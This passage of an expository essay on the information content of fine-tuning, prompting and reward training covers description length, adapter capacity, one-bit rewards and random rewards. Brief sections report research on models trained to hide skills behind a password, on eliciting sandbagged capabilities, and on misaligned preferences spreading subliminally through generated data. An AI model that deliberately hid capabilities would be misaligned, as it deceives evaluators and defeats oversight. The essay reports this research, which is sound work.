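Donoway and colleagues use simple cases to show how EDL behaves. In the first, the labels are random. With four equally likely options, each of 1,000 labels takes 2 bits to encode before training, new labels still take 2 bits afterwards, and the EDL is zero. The weights may have memorised all 2,000 bits, but those bits do not help with new examples. The result assumes that the model starts close to an even guess. If it began by giving one option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, a random label would take 2.62 bits on average, and the model could remove the extra 0.62 bits just by learning to guess evenly. If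 this excess fell steadily to zero over the first 100 examples, the EDL would be about 31 bits.

The second case concerns rare kinds of input. A rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.02 bits. A skill that matters only in rare situations can therefore add almost nothing to EDL per example, even if it is valuable or dangerous.

In the third case, a task consists of many separate concepts, and the model learns each one from its first example. EDL per example is low early on because, when the model has seen only 10 of 100 concepts, nearly all new examples involve concepts it hasn't learned. EDL per example rises as the model learns more concepts, then falls when most examples repeat concepts already learned. The fourth case adds a format, such as a fixed phrase before every answer, which the model learns quickly whether or not it can do the task.

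The table gives the expected EDL per example, in bits, when each concept saves 2 bits and the format saves 10 bits once the model has seen it:

| Training examples | One example shows the whole skill | 100 separate concepts | 100 concepts and a format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 180 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

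The first column falls from the start, the pattern Donoway and colleagues associate with elicitation. The second rises before it falls, which they take as a sign of teaching. It peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, when the model has seen 84% of the concepts. Seeing all of them takes about 519 examples on average.

The last column shows how the format can mislead. EDL per example falls by half between 10 and 50 examples, so a researcher who stopped at 50 would wrongly conclude that the model already knew the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

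### Experiments on real models

*Bits That Count*, a companion paper presented at ICML 2026, tests these predictions on models including Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion). The tasks range from arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions to instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues report that both patterns appeared across models and tasks, and that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough.

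The best evidence that the patterns reflect prior knowledge comes from an intervention. The researchers first taught a model a skill, for example multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a related task. Learning that task then looked like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. In a separate control, they randomly shuffled the labels, and EDL dropped to nearly zero.

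This also qualifies the conclusion of *Continually self-improving AI* that pretraining sets the true ceiling on a model's performance. By definition, training cannot elicit a skill the model never acquired. Further training can still teach that skill, but this takes more bits than eliciting one the model already has.

The companion experiments also varied the number of trainable parameters. To save memory, LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. It began to fall behind full fine-tuning when EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and about 1 bit for teaching. The teaching threshold is not far below the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that other researchers found when they filled models with facts or random tokens. The elicitation threshold is far below that range, so limited storage capacity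 probably does not explain why small adapters fail at elicitation. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open.

Other experiments also suggest that elicitation takes little information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits.

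*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) adapted a tiny pretrained language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews by training about 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, equal to around half a percent of its trainable parameter count. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The tasks and architectures differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

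### Data in the prompt or in the weights

A language model can also use examples without training if the user puts them in the prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) compares this method with fine-tuning, using the same measure for both. In each, the learner turns a sample S into a state W. With fine-tuning, W is the model's new weights. With a prompt, W is the temporary memory that the unchanged model computes as it reads and discards afterwards.

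Let Q be the answer to a new question. The model gives it probability p₀(Q) before receiving any data and p(Q|W) afterwards, so the data save log₂ [p(Q|W)/p₀(Q)] bits. Write P for the true probabilities. Multiplying and dividing by P(Q|W) and P(Q) splits the saving into three parts:

log₂ [p(Q|W)/p₀(Q)] = log₂ [P(Q|W)/P(Q)] + log₂ [P(Q)/p₀(Q)] − log₂ [P(Q|W)/p(Q|W)].

Averaged over samples and questions, each part is a familiar quantity. The first is the mutual information between state and answer, and the other two are relative entropies:

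expected gain = I(Q;W) + D(P(Q)‖p₀(Q)) − E[D(P(Q|W)‖p(Q|W))].

Chlon and Huang call these the bits stored, the prior repair and the decoding loss. The prior repair is the most bits a model can save by correcting its initial distribution over answers, without learning anything about the particular answer. The decoding loss is the number of bits lost by using the state less well than an ideal reader would. The identity holds for any model, but it requires a probability distribution over the tasks that could have arisen, as source information requires a prior over sources.

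For example, suppose a task labels film reviews A or B, and the two letters are equally likely to stand for "favourable". Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that a letter should follow the review, and the model gives A and B a probability of 0.01 each. Encoding the correct letter then takes 6.64 bits. A few labelled examples show which letter means "favourable", so the state stores 1 bit about the next answer. The prior repair is log₂ (0.5/0.01) = 5.64 bits. If the model now gives the correct letter a probability of 0.8, the decoding loss is 0.32 bits, and the gain is 1 + 5.64 − 0.32 = 6.32 bits.

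This explains a puzzling result that Min and colleagues reported in 2022: examples in a prompt can help even if their labels are random. In the film task, random labels carry no information about which letter means "favourable", so the first term is zero. But they do show that the answer is a single letter, A or B. If the model responds by giving each letter a probability of 0.5, it gains 5.64 bits, most of what it would gain from correct labels. The model can never gain more than the prior repair from random labels, and it gains less if it treats them as informative, because a confident wrong guess adds to the decoding loss.

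The identity also shows where an existing skill enters the calculation. Suppose a model cannot tell a favourable review from a hostile one. Correct examples still fix the meaning of the letters, so its state holds the same 1 bit, but the model cannot use it. It gives each letter a probability of 0.5, loses 1 bit in decoding and gains 5.64 bits, the same as it would from random labels. Elicitation with a few examples works when the model can already act on the choice they indicate. EDL does not separate these terms, so it rises both when the model learns which letters to use and when it learns what they mean.

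### Which method keeps more

The prior repair is the same for both methods, so it cancels when they are compared. The remaining difference comes from what each state fails to store and what each model fails to use. A prompt loses essentially nothing in storage if it fits in the model's window, the amount of text the model can read at once. By the data-processing inequality, no fine-tuned state can hold more information about the answer than the sample does. Fine-tuning can therefore beat such a prompt only by making up for the decoding loss, the information in the prompt that the model fails to use, and the size of its advantage is a lower limit on that loss. Chlon and Huang fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on passages of Shakespeare that also fitted into its prompt. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2 failed to use at least that much of the information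 in its prompt.

If the data exceed the window, the older examples drop out of the prompt, while fine-tuning can still use them. Chlon and Huang tested this with a small transformer trained to solve regression problems, for which they could calculate the information exactly. Fine-tuning overtook prompting at 128 examples with an 8-example window, and at 256 with a 16-example window. When all the examples fit in the window, prompting did better than fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits on a block of 16 test examples. Adapters that could store only 2 or 4 bits did worse than prompting with the 16-example window at every dataset size.

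Fine-tuning adds no storage, so if all the weights are trainable, the new data and the pretraining data have to share the same bits. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and can hold whatever fits in the context window, but the model has to read it again for every new conversation.

The two approaches share one quantity, the expected loss on a new question after a given number of examples. If a model trains on each example once, in random order, its average loss on the tenth example, just before training on it, equals its expected loss on a new question after nine examples. The first part of EDL, the total loss on the labels, is therefore the sum of the learning curve. Two learning curves can cross, so a lower total does not show which method is better at a particular sample size. For a prompt, the model only has to read the examples once to give every point on the curve, and on GPT-2 the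 totals agreed with separate measurements to within 1.5%.

Prompting and fine-tuning also differ in which skills they bring out. *The Elicitation Game*, an ICML 2025 paper, trained models to hide a skill unless the user supplied a password. Prompting could recover the hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover them on a coding task.

### What the bits leave out

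A low EDL suggests that the model already had a skill, but failing to elicit a skill with a few examples does not show that the model lacked it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studied models with suppressed abilities. Full fine-tuning of one 32-billion-parameter model on four demonstrations averaged 77% (± 32 points across five trials) on a set of science questions. A method that changed far fewer parameters averaged 89% (± 3 points). An evaluator who ran only one trial of the first method and got a low score might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

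Neither measure shows how a model improved. Donoway and colleagues stress that better prediction can come from understanding, memorised material or a superficial regularity in the data. Both measures use new examples from the same source as the training data, so they count improvement from a shortcut in full as long as the shortcut works on that source. If every favourable review in a dataset happened to be longer than every hostile one, a model that learned only to judge length would have a high EDL and a large gain, but it would misclassify short favourable reviews from elsewhere.

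They also don't show what else the model has learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, trained a student model on number sequences generated by another model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with them, and misaligned behaviour could spread the same way. An EDL calculated from the sequences would measure how much better the student predicts numbers, but not the change in its preferences. Researchers have to examine the model itself to find out what it has learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found that the differences indicated what the subject was.

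## A language model trained by reward: one bit per attempt

In supervised fine-tuning, every training example contains the right answer. In reward training, also called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempt and receives only a score. For maths and programming, the score is often pass or fail. A program computes the score by comparing the final answer with the correct one, or by running tests on the code.

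A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at each problem and subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage. GRPO then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

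### The information in a pass or a fail

A score with two possible values has at most 1 bit of entropy, and it has the full bit only if the model passes half the time.

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A 99% pass rate also gives an average of only 0.08 bits per attempt, the same as a 1% pass rate. With GRPO and groups of 16 attempts, about 85% of groups contain no pass when the pass rate is 1%, which is one reason to order problems from easy to hard. Game-playing programs that train against copies of themselves avoid these extremes, because evenly matched opponents each win about half the time.

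Suppose a model considers 100 answers equally likely. A supervised example that states the correct answer gives 6.64 bits, while trying one answer and learning whether it passes gives 0.08 bits, about 82 times less. A pass or fail result can never give more bits than the answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether an attempt passes. A model that learns only from pass or fail faces the same problem as the learner who had to find a single positive input among 1,024.

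### The information budget of a training run

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines turned this ceiling into an estimate for whole training runs. They consider information about the reward rule, meaning which attempts the checker accepts. The weight update for each attempt is the advantage multiplied by a direction, which is the change that would make the attempt more likely. The direction depends only on the attempt and the current weights, and the model wrote the attempt itself, so the direction contains nothing new about the rule. By the data-processing inequality, the update carries no more information about the rule than the advantage does, which is at most log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B values. Schulman and colleagues round this to one bit per attempt.

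In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reward, went through 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts, and so at most 5.3 million bits. Researchers have measured that models store 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter in pretraining. At that rate, fewer than 3 million parameters could hold all of it.

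The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares the information gained from reward training and from pretraining for the same amount of computation. Each pretraining token supplies up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes at least 10,000 tokens, so reward training supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. The essay estimates that reward training supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same computation.

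It checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4. Assuming a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and 10 trillion training tokens, the model could store at most about 3 bits per token. Measured storage capacity is closer to 3 bits per parameter, so 0.3 bits per token is more realistic, which is still 3,000 times what the reward supplies per token.

These figures are upper limits, and the essay warns that either kind of training may fall short of its limit. It also notes that some pretraining bits, such as those for the exact wording of a hasty online comment, are of very little use. The essay guesses that reward training works so well with so few bits because they are enough to make a model very good at the tasks a developer chooses, though not at a broad range of other tasks. It bases this guess on an analogy with older game-playing programs, one of which was superhuman at Go but could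 not play tic-tac-toe, rather than on measurements of language models.

The count covers only information about the reward rule. When an agent reads error messages or web pages during an attempt, the text it writes depends on them, so its updates can also carry information about the outside world. Schulman and colleagues add that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes GRPO. An algorithm that also learned to predict what it observes could extract much more information from each attempt.

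### How small an adapter can be

If a run supplies so few bits, a small set of trainable parameters should be able to store them. LoRA adapters can be used to test this. They replace a weight matrix W by W + γBA, where γ is a constant and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so adapting a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten for each of the 320,000 bits in the maths run.

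Thinking Machines found that, in training by reward, rank-1 adapters matched full training on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. On a larger and harder set, adapters of different ranks had almost the same learning curves as full training, and in every case the models learned to check their own work and go back over mistakes. But in supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as they would if they had reached their capacity.

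*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the 3.6-bit estimate for pretraining, goes much further. It keeps only the two strongest components of each weight matrix and trains a small correction to how they combine. The correction is a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, and training changes only the weights in that sum. Layers can share these weights, so the total can be as low as one.

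Training a 13-parameter adapter by reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and a 120-parameter adapter raised it to 95%. Supervised training with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold at most 208 bits. The run made about 90,000 attempts, so at one bit per attempt, the rewards could have supplied hundreds of times more information than the adapter could store.

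The gains on harder problems were also large. Over six sets of maths problems, the same model averaged 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full training. The method worked less well on smaller models, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same result. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

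Their explanation is that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer solutions. This fits the untrained Qwen model's scores on GSM8K, which are 76% in one experiment and 88.2% in another, whose baseline comes from a different study. A difference in test procedure therefore changes the score almost as much as training the 13 numbers does.

The adapter's design still matters. *PeRL* (2025) compared more than 12 kinds of adapter for reward training on maths and found that standard LoRA was not the best. For supervised training, *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that full training beat LoRA at every rank when a model had to learn multi-step procedures in three domains. In one 3-billion-parameter model, a rank-128 adapter could reproduce at most 42.5% of the change that full training made to the weights, measured by squared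 size. Another low-rank change might have worked equally well, so this figure alone does not prove that adapters must fail.

### What an adapter can hold

These comparisons assume that an adapter stores about as much per parameter as a whole model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested this with random sequences of 704 bits each, the same method that gave 3.6 bits per parameter in pretraining. They attached adapters to a small frozen model and trained them for 256,000 steps:

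| What they trained | Parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, MLP layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank 8, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Vectors added to the prompt | 36,000 | 0.19 |

MLP layers process each position in a text separately, and attention layers combine information from different positions. Adapters on MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much information as adapters of nearly equal size on attention layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, the ratio was more than four. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter changes the prediction at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

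An adapter can store random tokens without features learned in pretraining. On a frozen, randomly initialised model, it at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output was scaled so weakly that no token could get a probability above about 2%. After the researchers added one trainable number that multiplied the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on the pretrained models. A pretrained model makes confident predictions about ordinary text, and the adapter has to override these before it can store anything about random tokens.

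All the figures are lower bounds, because storage was still rising by 2 to 7% with each doubling of training time. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter after far shorter training. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes of its training data. This matters for privacy because developers often publish adapters on their own. The measured storage also means that capacity did not limit the rank-1 runs at Thinking Machines.

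### Planted secrets

Tan and colleagues then compared how much of this capacity supervised training and GRPO use. They used each method to train the same rank-4 adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on 2,000 three-digit additions. The base model solved 77% of new additions, and both methods raised this to about 94%. To measure how much the adapter stored about its training examples, they compared the bits it saved on the training answers with the bits it saved on an equal number of unseen answers. They used adapters trained on other additions to correct for chance differences between the two sets.

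Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the sample, and GRPO stored about 57. Each total is a tiny fraction of the millions of bits the adapter could hold. GRPO stored some because the model already gave the right answer most of the time, and the reward reinforces the whole of each right answer.

The difference was much larger for answers the model would rarely produce. The training data for another task included questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers were random numbers that appeared nowhere else. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in eight-digit ones. An eight-digit code has 26.4 bits. Supervised training stored 4.5 of them after the code appeared once in the data and 23.8 after it appeared 16 times. GRPO stored no bits of any of these numbers.

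For the eight-digit codes, the model never produced a correct answer, so it had almost nothing to learn from. For the most frequent two-digit codes, it made 1,536 attempts each, and up to ten matched. A single match is enough to identify a code, so an ideal learner could have stored it at once. For the code that matched ten times, GRPO reduced the encoding length by only 0.48 bits, because its updates were too weak to use the information in the rewards. GRPO also ran with a tenth of the learning rate of supervised training, a standard setting that may account for part of the gap.

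The experiment used one small model, two artificial tasks and an all-or-nothing reward. Tan and colleagues note that GRPO might store more under other rewards or with longer training.

### The bits needed to be right

The addition task suggests that reward training mostly strengthens answers the model can already give. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the mathematics for the ideal case. Let a(y) be the probability that the base model writes attempt y, and let A be its total probability of passing. Removing the failed attempts and rescaling the rest gives each correct attempt the probability

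p*(y) = a(y)/A.

Dymetman calls this the filtered model. For any model q that always passes, the relative entropy from the base model is

D(q‖a) = log₂(1/A) + D(q‖p*).

The last term is zero only if q is the filtered model, so log₂(1/A) is the smallest change that makes the model always right. This is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits per problem if the pass rate starts at 1%, 3.32 bits if it starts at 10%, and 19.9 bits if it starts at one in a million. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits.

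The same formula splits the code length of a worked solution. If the solution comes from the filtered model, the base model needs

−log₂ a(y) = log₂(1/A) − log₂ p*(y)

bits to encode it. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and takes about 1 bit per token, a typical figure for language-model data. Then 6.64 of its 1,000 bits distinguish right from wrong, and the other 993 specify which of the many right solutions it is. Supervised training pushes the model to learn all 1,000, while a reward concerns only the 6.64.

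Reward training is not as slow as the bit count alone would suggest. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford student project, Gernitis raised a small model's score on MATH from 37.5% to about 52% with 1,600 attempts, which provide at most 1,600 bits. This supports the main objection to the information argument, that a few bits about the goal can be more useful than many bits about something else. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a worked solution does not show which of its features matter, so supervised training stores irrelevant details along with useful ones. With rewards, features that help are correlated with passing, and the effects of the others average out over many attempts.

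Correcting one problem on its own takes 6.64 bits, and 32 attempts at a 1% pass rate supply only about 2.6. If every problem needed a separate correction, a run of the size described above would not supply enough bits. But a single change, such as working through a solution step by step, can raise the pass rate on thousands of problems at once. The 208-bit adapter must work this way, because it can hold less than 0.03 bits per training problem.

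A reward also does not determine how a model should divide probability among correct answers. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, of which only the first three are correct. The base model gives the five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The filtered model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and is 1 bit from the base model. A model that always gives the first answer earns the same reward but is 3.32 bits from the base model. Many developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base model. With a small penalty, the filtered model is the best possible result, but a real network usually cannot match it exactly. Training may then favour a model that passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time over one that passes 93% of the time with a natural mix of answers. This may explain why reward-trained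 models often do better than the base model with one attempt but worse with many.

### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when a coin toss decides the reward. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from elsewhere. Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) studied this with saved copies of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One copy came from the end of ordinary pretraining, and a later one had seen 5 billion further tokens of more selective data. They trained both on identical attempts with identical random rewards, 16 times each. On attempts written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. The later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

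The difference between 4.5 points and the best run is mostly luck. Random rewards push the model in random directions, and some of these happen to bring out a skill it already has. A researcher who picks the best of N runs by test score adds information about correctness, but at most log₂ N bits, or 4 bits for 16 runs.

The prompt can also supply information that the reward does not. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, no run scored above 23%.

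The one-bit limit therefore caps the information a reward adds but not how much a model's behaviour can change. Mao and colleagues describe training as raising V-information, because a maths question already determines its answer and the model only has to get better at extracting it. Two of their OLMo copies scored 3.5% on arithmetic before training. With rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. The current pass rate is therefore an incomplete guide to how much a model can improve from the 6.64 bits.

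### Denser rewards

A score with more possible values can carry more information. A whole-number mark from 0 to 10 allows up to log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits. The Oxford essay puts the ceiling for a 32-bit reward at 32 bits but calls it doubtful that a model could use more than a few of them. Another option is to give several scores per attempt, one for each step of a solution or each token.

Gernitis tested whether denser rewards need larger adapters. He trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO under three kinds of reward, changing nothing else:

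| Reward | Scores per attempt | Rank-1 accuracy | Full-training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | One | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Plausibility of each step | One per step | 46.7% at its peak | 48.3% at its peak |
| Agreement with a larger model | One per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank-1 adapters did as well as full training in every case. Gernitis concludes that training dynamics, not the information in the reward, determine how large an adapter has to be. But his runs were short, and 1,600 attempts of up to 1,536 tokens each may not have supplied enough information to fill even the smallest adapter.

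The sparsest reward gave the best results, which again suggests that the content of the bits matters more than their number. The per-token reward taught the model to resemble the larger model, which is only indirectly related to being right. The per-step reward came from a separate model that judged whether each step looked plausible, without access to the correct answer. Every step counted toward this reward, so longer solutions could receive a higher one. The updates became unstable early in training, and the model being trained then wrote more and more steps until it ran out of space before giving an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero.

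### Learning from scratch

A model that never passes gets the same score every time, so its score has zero entropy. Suppose an untrained model had to learn the next token by reward, guessing among 100,000 equally likely tokens. It would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of guessing the right token at least once. A pretraining example contains the correct token, which gives the model 16.6 bits, while the reward for a guess gives it 0.00018 bits on average.

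A model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Filling it by reward alone, at no more than one bit per attempt, would take at least 29 billion attempts, more than 5,000 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made. Reward training works on language models because pretraining has already supplied nearly all the bits and raised the pass rate above zero. Near the end of pretraining, developers also add data that resembles the target tasks, which makes reward training work better.

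Programs that learned games without human examples needed a richer signal or a very large number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, learned from a search at every move as well as from wins and losses. Its network learned to predict the probabilities that the search assigned to the possible moves, so each game gave it hundreds of detailed targets instead of one bit.

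### Which information to seek

GRPO samples attempts from the model's current behaviour and does not select them for how informative they will be. An agent could instead choose its actions partly for what it would learn from them, like the learner who found a cut-off by binary search. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) points out that communication aims to send as many bits as possible, whereas an agent needs bits only as a means to reward. The agent therefore has to weigh what it gives up to gain each bit against the reward that bit brings.

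One of their examples is an agent that repeatedly chooses a coin from a row and tosses it. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, their chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each head earns a point. Naming the best coin takes 9.97 bits, and that coin lands heads about 99.9% of the time. Naming the first coin in the row with at least a 0.9 chance of heads takes 4.7 bits on average, and that coin lands heads about 95% of the time. An agent with only 500 tosses cannot try every coin even once, so the easier goal is better for it.

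Lu and colleagues use the term "learning target" for what an agent sets out to learn. A good target takes few bits to learn and leaves little regret, which is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour. They apply the same reasoning to memory, because an agent in a complex environment cannot store its whole history and has to keep what will help it earn reward later.

In the coin example, the first 4.7 bits raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.95 points per toss, and the remaining 5.3 bits add only 0.05. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves that in another problem, where the unknown parameter is continuous, each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats (2.9 bits) of information about that parameter.
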